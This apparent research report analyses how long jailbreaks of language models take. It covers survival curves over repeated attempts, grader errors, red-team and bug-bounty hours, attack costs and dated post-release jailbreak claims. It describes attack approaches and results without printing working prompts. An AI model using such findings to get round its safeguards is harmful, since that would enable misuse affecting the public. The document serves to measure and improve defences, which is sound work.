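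Halder and colleagues explain the minimum chance of an unsafe response with a model from the physics of spin glasses, disordered magnets whose energy landscape has many separate valleys. Each response falls into one of the valleys, some of which count as unsafe. A weak attack shifts a little probability into the unsafe valleys but leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law. Under a strong attack, even the safest prompt has some chance of an unsafe response, which gives the exponential. The spin-glass model allows only two tokens, so it shows how a crossover could arise but doesn't establish that it arises this way in real language models. In their experiments, the curve for a strong OpenAI model stayed roughly straight under attack, while the curve for a small Llama model bent sharply.

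Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects both the fixed index and the minimum. This account also comes from the physics of glasses. Each prompt has a barrier E = −ln p, and the barriers follow an approximate bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, so the chances are roughly log-normal. Survival is the average over prompts of exp(−Np):

S(N) ≈ average of exp(−N × exp(−E))

To find the steepness of the log-log curve, also called the local exponent, let w be the number that satisfies w × exp(w) = s²N × exp(−m). Then

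steepness ≈ w/s² + w/(2(1 + w)²)

As N grows, w grows roughly like ln N. The steepness therefore rises without limit, but slowly.

To compare the three formulas, suppose that 77% of prompts are unbroken after 10 attempts and 37% after 100. The log-normal curve passes through these points with m = 4.40 and s = 1.76, Biroli's estimates for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The other two rows use values chosen so that their curves match the same two points.

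| Chances per attempt | S(10) | S(100) | S(1,000) | S(10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, α = 0.46 | 77% | 37% | 13% | 4.7% |
| Log-normal | 77% | 37% | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| Power law with a minimum chance of 0.1% | 77% | 37% | 6.4% | 3 in a million |

In a set of 400 prompts, the beta curve would leave about 19 unbroken after 10,000 attempts, and the log-normal curve would leave about 2. The log-normal curve and the one with a minimum differ by only 3 prompts at 1,000 attempts, so they are much harder to tell apart.

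In a fourth proposal, *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* relates success to the attacker's computing power rather than the number of attempts. It uses a saturating exponential, a curve that approaches a ceiling exponentially. A ceiling below 100% would mean that some prompts never work.

### Testing the forecasts at 10,000 attempts

Biroli's main data come from two open Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 400 prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Biroli fitted the competing formulas to a first run of 100 attempts per prompt and compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 attempts per prompt.

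Beyond the first 100 attempts, the log-normal forecast of S(N) was wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both models (an average error of 0.09 in its base-10 logarithm). The beta forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model (an error of 0.22) and 1.9 on the larger (0.29). On the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed in accuracy only after S had fallen below 1 in 1,000. Such a small share can be measured with 400 prompts because Biroli averages each prompt's estimated probability of surviving N attempts instead of counting the prompts left.

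The result also held for prompts that Biroli left out of the fit. With stricter judging, a log-normal curve fitted to half the prompts predicted the survival of the other half with an error of 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the beta curve.

The forecast from 100 attempts used 30,000 responses per prompt, because Biroli sampled 300 responses for every attempt in the first run. That is three times as many responses per prompt as in the 10,000-attempt run. The test is a good check on the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a team with only 100 responses per prompt could forecast equally well.

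Biroli's other evidence against a power law is the local exponent, which on the smaller model rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 within a few hundred attempts, with no plateau. Under a power law, the exponent should also rise at first, but then level off. With the beta distribution in the table above, it starts near zero, reaches 0.41 at 100 attempts and 0.45 at 1,000, and then stays just below 0.46.

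The larger model gives the clearer answer, because up to 5,000 attempts no single prompt accounts for more than half of S(N).

| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local exponent, main judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Local exponent, stricter judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

A power law whose exponent had settled by 100 attempts can't produce either row, but one that settles later still could. If the density of chances is flat just above zero, the exponent eventually settles at 1, which neither row has reached. The data favour the log-normal curve over the beta as a forecast for the next few thousand attempts, but they don't show that the exponent keeps rising forever.

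### How a finite set of prompts ends

Any test set has a limited number of prompts, P, and this alone changes the end of the curve. With chances p₁ to p_P, the measured survival is

S(N) = (1/P) × [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N]

Let p₁ be the smallest chance. Taking its term outside the brackets gives

S(N) = ((1 − p₁)^N / P) × [1 + ((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))^N + …]

Each ratio inside the brackets is below 1, so its Nth power approaches zero as N grows. This leaves (1 − p₁)^N/P, an exponential whose decay rate depends only on the hardest prompt. If the hardest prompt can never work, p₁ is zero and the curve levels off at 1/P. The curve for a finite set of prompts therefore ends in an exponential or a plateau, whatever distribution the prompts came from.

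The tail changes from a power law to an exponential at around N = 1/p₁, where p₁ is the hardest prompt's chance of success per attempt. For Biroli's smaller model, p₁ was roughly 0.9%, so the change came at about 111 attempts. After that, the local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. On a log-log plot, an exponential has a steepness of N × p₁, which is about 90 at 10,000 attempts.

Adding prompts delays the crossover, because a larger set usually includes harder ones. With the log-normal curve in the earlier table, the hardest of 400 prompts would have a chance of roughly 1 in 11,000, and the hardest of 4,000 about 1 in 37,000. With the beta curve, the hardest of 400 would have a chance of about 1 in 8 million. If chances followed that beta distribution, the size of the prompt set could not explain a crossover after a few thousand attempts.

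Biroli argues that the crossover Halder and colleagues reported is consistent with this effect. The effect would explain why they saw the crossover in a weak model but not in a strong one, since attempts reach a weak model's hardest prompt sooner. Biroli also drew random subsets of the 400 prompts and found that larger subsets broke away from the log-normal curve later. If there were a true minimum chance of success, the breakaway would eventually stop shifting as the subsets grew, because no added prompt could have a lower chance. But in small sets it would shift even with a minimum, so subsets of these 400 prompts can't exclude a minimum much lower than the chances observed, though a much larger prompt set would settle the question.

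A judge's false alarms can also make the tail exponential. If the judge wrongly flags a fixed share of safe responses, every prompt appears to have at least that chance of working, so the measured curve ends in an exponential even with unlimited prompts. Something like this happened in Biroli's data. On the 20 hardest prompts for the smaller model, a human check of 97 responses that only the main judge had flagged found 2 that were harmful. The early breakaway at 111 attempts therefore reflects the judge's errors on those prompts more than the model's weakness.

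### Prompts that never work

Biroli's estimate of the mean barrier for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.05 to 2.75 when a revised method included prompts with few or no jailbreaks. The earlier method fitted each of the 100 prompts separately and dropped the 20 with too few jailbreaks to fit, including those with none. The revised method keeps all 100 and treats a prompt with no jailbreaks as censored, so it still counts as evidence of a low chance of jailbreak.

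A barrier of 2.05 means a 13% chance per attempt and one of 2.75 means 6.4%, so dropping the resistant prompts makes the typical prompt look twice as easy. It changes the tail far more, because it also lowers the estimated spread of the barriers from 1.89 to 1.36. If the barriers followed a bell curve, about 0.02% of prompts would have a chance below 1 in 1,000 with the resistant prompts dropped, compared with 1.4%, about 80 times as many, with them kept.

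The baseline that Feng and colleagues improved on makes the opposite mistake, because it counts slow prompts as unbreakable and so creates a plateau.

### What the judges counted

For the smaller Qwen model, Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. By these labels, only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge and 88% for responses that both flagged. Switching from the main judge to the stricter one on identical responses cut the share flagged from 4.4% to 0.3%, raised the mean barrier from 3.07 to 6.53, and lowered the typical chance per attempt from 4.6% to 0.15%.

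The comparison between formulas is more robust than the estimates. Under the main judge, the stricter judge and a rule requiring both to agree, the log-normal forecasts had errors between 0.02 and 0.09, while the beta forecasts had errors between 0.10 and 0.29.

Neither judge measures the true waits reliably, because both also miss harmful responses. Biroli found 3 harmful responses among 96 that both judges had passed as harmless. At that rate, the judges would have missed roughly 120,000 harmful responses among the 3.8 million or so they passed, about four times as many as they caught. Some prompts that count as unbroken after 10,000 attempts under the stricter rules may have worked much earlier.

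*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar dependence on the judge. Repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed on 100% of them when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but on 50% with a stricter grader and 42% in an informal manual review. The paper leaves open whether the extra successes from repetition are real or come from incoherent answers that pass the grader.

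The choice of models and prompts limits Biroli's conclusions further. All five models are open and small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the main results use one prompt set. In a check with 200 HarmBench prompts on the smaller Qwen model, the log-normal curve again had the lower error under the main judge, at 0.11 against 0.19 for the beta. Under the two stricter rules, 86 and 135 of the 200 prompts never worked in 1,950 attempts, and all the forecasts were close to the outcome. With so many prompts surviving, these results can't distinguish the tails.

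### From random attempts to human searchers

People searching for a jailbreak notice what nearly worked, abandon what failed and borrow ideas from one another, so they aren't making independent random attempts. Biroli excludes attacks that revise each attempt based on earlier ones, and the other formulas also rely on each prompt having a constant chance of success.

The tail can still be a power law in hours of work if learning affects all prompts equally. If a searcher's accumulated hazard on a prompt grows like p × t^k, where t is hours of work, instead of in proportion to N, then a power law N^(−α) becomes t^(−kα). A searcher who improves steadily, with k = 2, doubles the tail index, while one who is running out of ideas, with k = 0.5, halves it. The tail becomes exponential only if skill compounds so quickly that the accumulated hazard grows exponentially. An index measured in random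 attempts therefore can't be read as an index in hours, even if both tails are power laws.

Differences in difficulty between requests probably carry over to some extent. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took and found that the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. If some requests are hard on most models, they may be hard for human attackers too. The correlations fell to 0.3 to 0.5 for pairs that included a model with an unusual defence, so difficulty also depends on the model.

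The tail can also disappear when the attacker has a different goal. All the curves above describe someone who keeps attacking the same prompt. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a harmful request at random for each attempt and would accept an answer to any of them. Every attempt then has the same average chance, α/(α + β), and the probability of no success is

S(N) = (β/(α + β))^N

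This is an exponential. With the beta distribution in the earlier table, such an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within about 20 attempts, even though 13% of individual prompts would still have failed after 1,000 attempts each. A model's first forbidden answer comes from the easier prompts rather than the hardest ones, which the heavy tail describes.

The wait for a universal jailbreak depends on how hard a single discovery is, which the spread of chances across separate prompts doesn't measure. That spread also doesn't measure how much the chances vary across models. Testing hundreds of prompts on one model can show whether some of its prompts are extremely resistant, but estimating how many models are extremely resistant requires a large sample of models. Hughes and colleagues attacked eight models with text, and Biroli attacked five.

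## Timed expert testing and bug bounties before release

Random attempts show how much prompts differ in difficulty, but human attackers learn from their failures. Most of the evidence about these attackers comes from tests that developers arrange before releasing a model. The testers include *red-teamers*, specialists who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and outsiders who compete for rewards in *bug bounties*. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the testing documents that accompany new models.

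The results seem to conflict. Specialists have repeatedly found universal jailbreaks in less than a working day, while participants in some bounties have together spent 1,000 hours or more without finding one.

### The recorded times

In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, while the later one took over 7 hours and required a new attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute describes a similar gap between recent models from different companies, with one taking about 30 minutes and another 5 hours, but he calls time "a pretty rough metric".

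The institute also tests models for their developers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for the next generation in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks kept working through long agentic tasks.

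Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the institute's red-teamers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes take the model through several steps of a malicious agentic task. When Anthropic released the model, they were still trying to make it complete long tasks reliably.

The table lists these times alongside other testers' results, including those from the bug bounties that Sharma and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues ran on Anthropic's classifiers.

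| Model or safeguards | Tester | Event | Effort | Censored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed systems | UK institute | Universal jailbreak, biology | 10 minutes | No |
| System released six months later | UK institute | Universal jailbreak, biology | Over 7 hours | No |
| One unnamed model | UK institute | Jailbreak for biological misuse | About 5 hours | No |
| The same unnamed model | UK institute | Jailbreak for other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | No |
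| GPT-5.5 | UK institute | Universal jailbreak, cybersecurity | 6 hours | No |
| GPT-5.6, every round | UK institute | Universal jailbreak, cybersecurity | Often within hours | No |
| Fable 5 | UK institute | Answers to single cyberattack questions | A few hours | No |
| Fable 5 | UK institute | Some steps of agentic cyberattacks | About 2 more days | No |
| Fable 5 | UK institute | Reliable completion of long agentic tasks | Still testing at release | Yes |
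| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Public bounty | Universal jailbreak, cybersecurity | About 1,000 pooled hours | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Trajectory Labs | Universal jailbreak, cybersecurity | About 5 days on one technique | Yes |
| Safeguards like Fable 5's | 10a Labs | One ransomware task | About 20 hours | Yes |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Bounty | Universal jailbreak, weapons | About 4,720 pooled hours | Yes |
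| Later classifiers of the same design | Bounty | Universal jailbreak, weapons | 27 hours on average, four finds | No |
| Redesigned classifiers | Bounty | Universal jailbreak, weapons | 100 hours, one find | No |
| January 2026 classifiers | Anthropic's red-teamers | Universal jailbreak, weapons | Over 1,700 pooled hours | Yes |

The institute warns against using its times for Fable 5 to rank that model against others, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. After the institute tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and a configuration error kept the institute from checking the final version.

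Participants in the 1,000-hour bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model than Fable 5, behind safeguards that Anthropic considers similar but not identical to Fable 5's. The 1,000-hour total is an inference from about 100,000 attempts, or 36 seconds each. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak of any kind. Anthropic continued it as work paid by the hour, citing its difficulty and a wish to keep participants engaged. If participants had lost interest and left, the search would have ended because the target was hard, which is informative censoring.

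The classifier tests have the longest history. Sharma and colleagues published the results of the first bounty in January 2025. They estimated participants' effort from usage logs and calibrated the estimate with self-reported hours. The estimate is 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), though they warn that the self-reports may have made it too high. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Under a constant hazard, the 3/T upper limit for 4,720 hours is about 0.0006 per hour, which implies a median wait of at least 1,090 hours.

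Individual testers later needed far less time than that. Cunningham and colleagues retested the same general design on a newer Claude model, and participants found four universal jailbreaks, reporting an average of 27 hours for each. The model, the questions and the classifiers had all changed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, reading the first result as "a jailbreak takes about 1,000 hours" would have led to a poor forecast of the second.

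Cunningham and colleagues then switched to a classifier that assesses each answer together with the question. Testers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design, so the rate fell by about half. But if the two designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

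### A search priced in dollars

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI measured how much money the search for a jailbreak takes. In July 2026 they tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 more that an experienced red-teamer put together.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
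| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No find; limit above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No find; limit above $14,000 |

The average cost is the money spent divided by the number of finds, which is the reciprocal of the constant-hazard estimate with dollars in place of hours. The price depends on how it is defined. For cybersecurity requests on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24. Timm and colleagues estimate $206 for an attacker who also has to confirm that the jailbreak is reliable, after adjusting for near-duplicates among the finds.

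For the models that held, Timm and colleagues calculated the limit of about $14,200 by entering three finds where they had observed none, as in the 3/T limit, so it is not a budget at which testing stopped. It applies to the average cost, not to what any one attacker would spend. If the average were exactly $14,200 and every combination had the same chance of success, one attacker in 20 would find a universal jailbreak for less than about $730.

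The limit also does not cover attackers who use other search methods. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses. The UK institute used a broader set of methods on GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks within hours, although the institute had privileged access and OpenAI worked to block each reported attack before launch.

Grading errors may explain some of the zeros. No combination was universal for biological requests on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in a check against human labels, the automated grader missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. If it missed a third of the successes for every combination, one that worked on every request would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be quite that uniform, because ten expert combinations passed the biological test on the older Grok 4.3. Grading errors are a poor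 explanation for the zeros on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 responses from earlier models by the same two companies, after rechecking disputed labels.

### What 1,000 hours without a find can rule out

The institute succeeded in six hours on GPT-5.5 and often within hours on GPT-5.6, faster than would be likely if every hour of work had the same chance of success, whoever did it. Under that assumption, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would limit the hazard to about 0.003 per hour, and a six-hour search would succeed less than 2% of the time.

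For Fable 5, the bounty and institute results mostly agree when both are judged by the same kind of success. The bounty asked for attacks that completed a full set of agentic tasks. The institute had not found one either, since its early finds covered only single answers and parts of longer tasks. Its unfinished search is consistent with the bounty's limit of 0.003 successes per hour, because at that rate even a 50-hour search would fail 86% of the time. Bounty participants also had lesser successes, finding two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks.

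Differences in the event being timed can't explain the OpenAI results, because the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was both universal and agentic. OpenAI's safeguards may have been weaker, and the GPT-5.6 testers had better information. They could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' labels in real time, none of which an ordinary attacker would see. Anthropic's bounty participants, by contrast, could not connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them.

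The best evidence that skill matters too comes from cases where different people attacked the same system. Participants in one bounty submitted 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools.

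In FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert's combinations, drawn from the same set of techniques, were therefore about 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. These results reflect the judgement of a single red-teamer, which made no visible difference on the two models that withstood the attacks.

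When people differ this much, a pooled total says little about the best of them. If person i works for tᵢ hours at a constant hazard rᵢ, the chance that nobody succeeds is

exp(−(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …))

A search that finds no jailbreak therefore limits only the sum in brackets, which can be at most about 3. Suppose specialists contributed 10 of the 1,000 hours. Their hazard could then be as high as 3/10, or 0.3 per hour, which gives a median time to jailbreak of 2.3 hours. The bounty could not rule out a jailbreak that takes a specialist six hours.

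Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and did not treat its 1,000 hours as a forecast for experts. It planned to update the classifiers quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

Specialists also build on earlier work. The 10-minute jailbreak relied on a weakness that somebody else had found and published, and the total leaves out the time it took to find. OpenAI says its outside red-teamers build up knowledge over many launches. Trajectory Labs, a security firm, used one strategy against Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to complete a hard task, exploiting a flaw in the Firefox browser. The recorded effort is five days, but that covers only the time needed to adapt an attack the firm had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards. An expert's six hours are therefore the extra time a new model took,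 given what the expert already knew.

### A thousand people for an hour each

Even among equally skilled people, the result depends on how the hours are divided. Suppose half of all testers would succeed within 50 hours of work, and each person's wait follows a Weibull distribution. If n people work separately for t hours each, the chance that nobody succeeds is

2^(−n(t/50)^k)

If k is above 1, people become more likely to succeed as they get to know the system, while a k below 1 means they use up their best ideas early.

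| How testers spend 1,000 hours | Nobody succeeds, k = 2 | Nobody succeeds, k = 1 | Nobody succeeds, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people for 1 hour each | 76% | 1 in a million | practically never |
| 100 people for 10 hours each | 6% | 1 in a million | practically never |
| 10 people for 100 hours each | practically never | 1 in a million | 0.006% |
| 1 person for 1,000 hours | practically never | 1 in a million | 5% |

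Unless the hazard is constant, the result depends on how the testing hours are divided among people. If testers need to learn the system first, a large group who each work briefly will usually find nothing, even though half of them would have succeeded if they had each worked for 50 hours. If testers instead run out of ideas, the group does far better than one person working for a long time. The table assumes that testers' results are independent, but in real groups they are not.

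The 27-hour average from Anthropic's bounty could reflect learning, since the successful testers had worked for days, or a constant hazard, which also produces late finds among people who stay for a long time. To distinguish the two, an analyst also needs the hours of everyone who failed. The hazard in each person's first five hours of work, for example, is the number of finds made in that period divided by the total hours all participants spent in it, and later periods are calculated the same way. Two finds after hour 20 would point to a rising hazard if most participants had left within a few hours, but not if most had stayed past hour 20.

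Cunningham and colleagues also compare systems by their shortest discovery time, which depends heavily on the number of testers. If n equally skilled people each have a constant hazard r, the first discovery takes 1/(nr) hours on average. Ten times as many testers would cut that average to a tenth, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

OpenAI reports extensive testing of GPT-5.6 that can't be used to estimate a hazard rate. Four private organisations attacked the model's safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI fixed what they found before launch, but it doesn't report how many weaknesses they found or how many hours they spent. The best attack from OpenAI's own automated search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. These percentages measure how often one attack succeeded rather than how long it took to find.

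### From single times to a distribution

Large differences between models are clearest when the same attacker tries them all. FAR.AI's counts of 63, 18, 0 and 0 differ too much to be due to chance. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could spend up to 400 turns on each short cybersecurity task. Under this attack, Opus 4.7 completed 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Fable 5 completed 5%, each with the safeguards it shipped with.

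A single pair of times is weaker evidence, even when the gap is as large as 10 minutes against 7 hours. If two systems have the same constant hazard, the chance that one wait is at least c times the other is

2/(c + 1)

For a 42-fold gap, this chance is about 5%. It rises to 14% if the waits for both systems follow the same Lomax distribution with α = 1. A single comparison is therefore weaker evidence of which system is stronger when the tail is heavier. The institute probably also chose this pair for its striking contrast, and a gap this large is more likely to turn up somewhere among many tests than these percentages imply.

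The two attacks still support a real difference, since a public weakness was enough to break the earlier system and the later one required something new. The true gap may be wider than 42-fold. Davies says the institute's attacks become more sophisticated each time defences improve, so an hour of its work was probably more effective in the second test than in the first.

Companies have built dedicated safeguards against biological misuse, which may explain the differences between domains. Davies attributes the gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes on one model to that investment. General capability appears to be a poor substitute for such safeguards, since models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness to attack in a public contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan.

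None of these tests measures the tail of the waiting-time distribution. Even seven completed waits on comparable models would be too few to determine the shape of the hazard. The standard error of an estimated Weibull k is roughly 0.78k/√n, so if the estimate from seven waits were 0.7, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.2, which includes both a steeply falling hazard and a constant one. The published times are even less informative because they mix models, domains, definitions and levels of access. Pooling them would produce a falling hazard even if the hazard in each test were constant, because the easier targets would tend to be broken first.

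As of its trends report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but that doesn't rule out a minority of very resistant models. If it had tested 20 systems and broken them all, up to 14% of similar systems could still withstand that kind of test, at 95% confidence. Finding out whether those systems would hold for another week or another decade would take much longer searches than the ones in the table.

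Selective reporting of these times distorts the tail in both directions. When a report illustrates progress with only its shortest and longest waits, the spread looks wider and the tail heavier than in the full results. The tail looks lighter when a system card gives the hours for a successful attack but not for an unfinished one, because this leaves out the longest waits. Analysts could correct for both if testers published every search, with the hours each person worked, the event they were aiming for and the reason they stopped.

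## What has been recorded after models were released

Testers count the hours they spend attacking a model before its release. After release, anyone can attack it and nobody adds up the hours. Most of the evidence is dated announcements, so the time to the first jailbreak is measured in calendar time and depends on which announcement an analyst accepts as the first.

### One launch, three waiting times

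Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Within about two days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got round its safeguards and obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. When the safeguards block a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the outputs that Anthropic said were not from Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8.

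Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, separately got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told US officials about this on the evening of 11 June. The next day the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that recorded the loss of access at 9:59 pm Eastern time on 12 June, less than four days after the launch.

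Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. By then Anthropic accepted that the technique had bypassed the safeguards, but considered it minor because every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak.

| Event that counts as a jailbreak | What happened | Wait from release |
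|---|---|---|
| Any public claim of a bypass | Pliny's claim, around 11 June | About 2 days |
| A bypass that the developer confirms | Amazon told officials on 11 June; Anthropic confirmed it on 30 June | 2 days at most, or 21 if dated by the confirmation |
| A universal jailbreak | None known on 30 June | Censored at 21 days, or at under 4 days of public access |

The censored wait has two values because the public could not attack Fable 5 for most of the 21 days. An analyst who records "more than 21 days" includes more than two weeks in which the safeguards faced hardly any attackers. The censoring is also informative, because a reported jailbreak led to the end of access.

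Under a looser definition, a model could count as jailbroken before the clock starts at release. For example, SC Media reports two single-task jailbreaks from the pre-release bounty.

Researchers would code the episode differently depending on which published account they used. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blamed the shutdown on Pliny's jailbreak, whereas Axios and Anthropic trace it to Amazon's report. The number of finders is also uncertain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to reports that Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Axios mentions calls to officials from at least five other companies but does not say that each had its own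 jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had received one jailbreak.

People who saw the same evidence also disagreed about its severity. Officials treated Amazon's finding as a threat to national security. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the model had given the kind of help defenders need from it.

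### When the definition of the event moves

A severity threshold would let analysts exclude trivial bypasses, but its meaning has to stay the same throughout the observation period. The draft scale that Anthropic published after the episode runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. It combines how much capability an attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easy the jailbreak is to turn into an attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to obtain. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the initial rating is 0. Amazon's technique would probably receive that rating, given what the other models could do.

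Capability gain depends on what other tools could do on the date of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The recorded hazard of a "medium or worse" jailbreak can fall as a model ages, even if its safeguards have not become harder to bypass. A jailbreak counts only if it exceeds public tools by enough, so if attackers keep finding jailbreaks at a steady rate while those tools improve, fewer of the later ones will count.

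Publication has the opposite effect. A technique scores zero for ease of obtaining it while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is public. A jailbreak could therefore cross the threshold on the day somebody posts it, months after its discovery. Analysts can avoid both problems by scoring each jailbreak against the tools available on the model's release date and recording its publication as a separate event.

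### Dated claims about other models

There appears to be no systematic dataset of times from release to first jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by the cost of a jailbreak, not by the time until one is found. The closest thing to a register is the public disclosure pages of 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells security-testing tools. One page (0DIN, 2026) describes a low-severity technique that its finder disclosed on 15 July 2025 and lists xAI's Grok 4 among the affected models. Another (0DIN, 2026) gives a disclosure date of 18 December 2025 and lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

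For other releases, the evidence comes from news reports and company documents. Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026), an article on a small website, reports a claim by the Seoul security firm AIM Intelligence. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, covers the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Release | Recorded claim | Wait from release |
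|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Low-severity technique, disclosed 15 July 2025 (0DIN) | 6 days at most |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Low-severity technique, disclosed 18 December 2025 (0DIN) | 1 day at most |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 February 2026 | Instructions for biological and chemical weapons (AIM Intelligence) | 5 days at most |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks (UK AI Security Institute) | Found before release |
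| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No critical-severity jailbreak known (Anthropic) | Censored on launch day |

All of these entries are imperfect measurements. The two from 0DIN rest on the assumption that the finder had tested the new model by the time of disclosure. If 0DIN added Gemini 3 Flash to its list later, the true wait could be much longer than a day.

AIM Intelligence says it jailbroke Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes, in tests that began immediately after the release. The firm announced its result five days after the release, but it may have spent very little of that time searching. A security firm also has a commercial reason to announce such a result.

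*Policy Pulse* reports the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol and the institute's success "within hours" in the same headline. Those were hours of testing before the launch, so someone coding the data from the headline might wrongly record the time from release to jailbreak as a few hours.

The Fable 5.1 entry contains no information about the time until a jailbreak, because observation stopped on the day it began. Analysts also can't combine it with the Fable 5 record, because Anthropic reports on "critical severity" jailbreaks for Fable 5.1 and universal jailbreaks for Fable 5.

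0DIN published the first technique 265 days after its disclosure and the second after 204 days. An analyst who searched the company's public pages on 1 March 2026 would have found neither. Such delays make the newest models look the most resistant, because more of the jailbreaks for them are still unpublished.

### Jailbreaks that work on arrival

0DIN runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model as soon as the model is available. Hall reports that 11 of these jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 130 on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. If one working technique from the catalogue counts as a jailbreak, the calendar wait is zero for all three models, and they differ only in how many techniques worked.

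The counts suggest that Anthropic's models are becoming harder to attack with old techniques, but they are weaker evidence about new ones. Developers can train a model against jailbreaks they know about, so the count could fall even if attackers with new techniques needed no more time than before. Hall also calls 11 a minimum, because the suspension interrupted the testing.

A distribution of waits therefore needs a separate term for models that fall at once. If a share q of models yields to existing techniques on release, and the other models have the survival function S₁(t), then just after release and from then on

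S(t) = (1 − q) × S₁(t)

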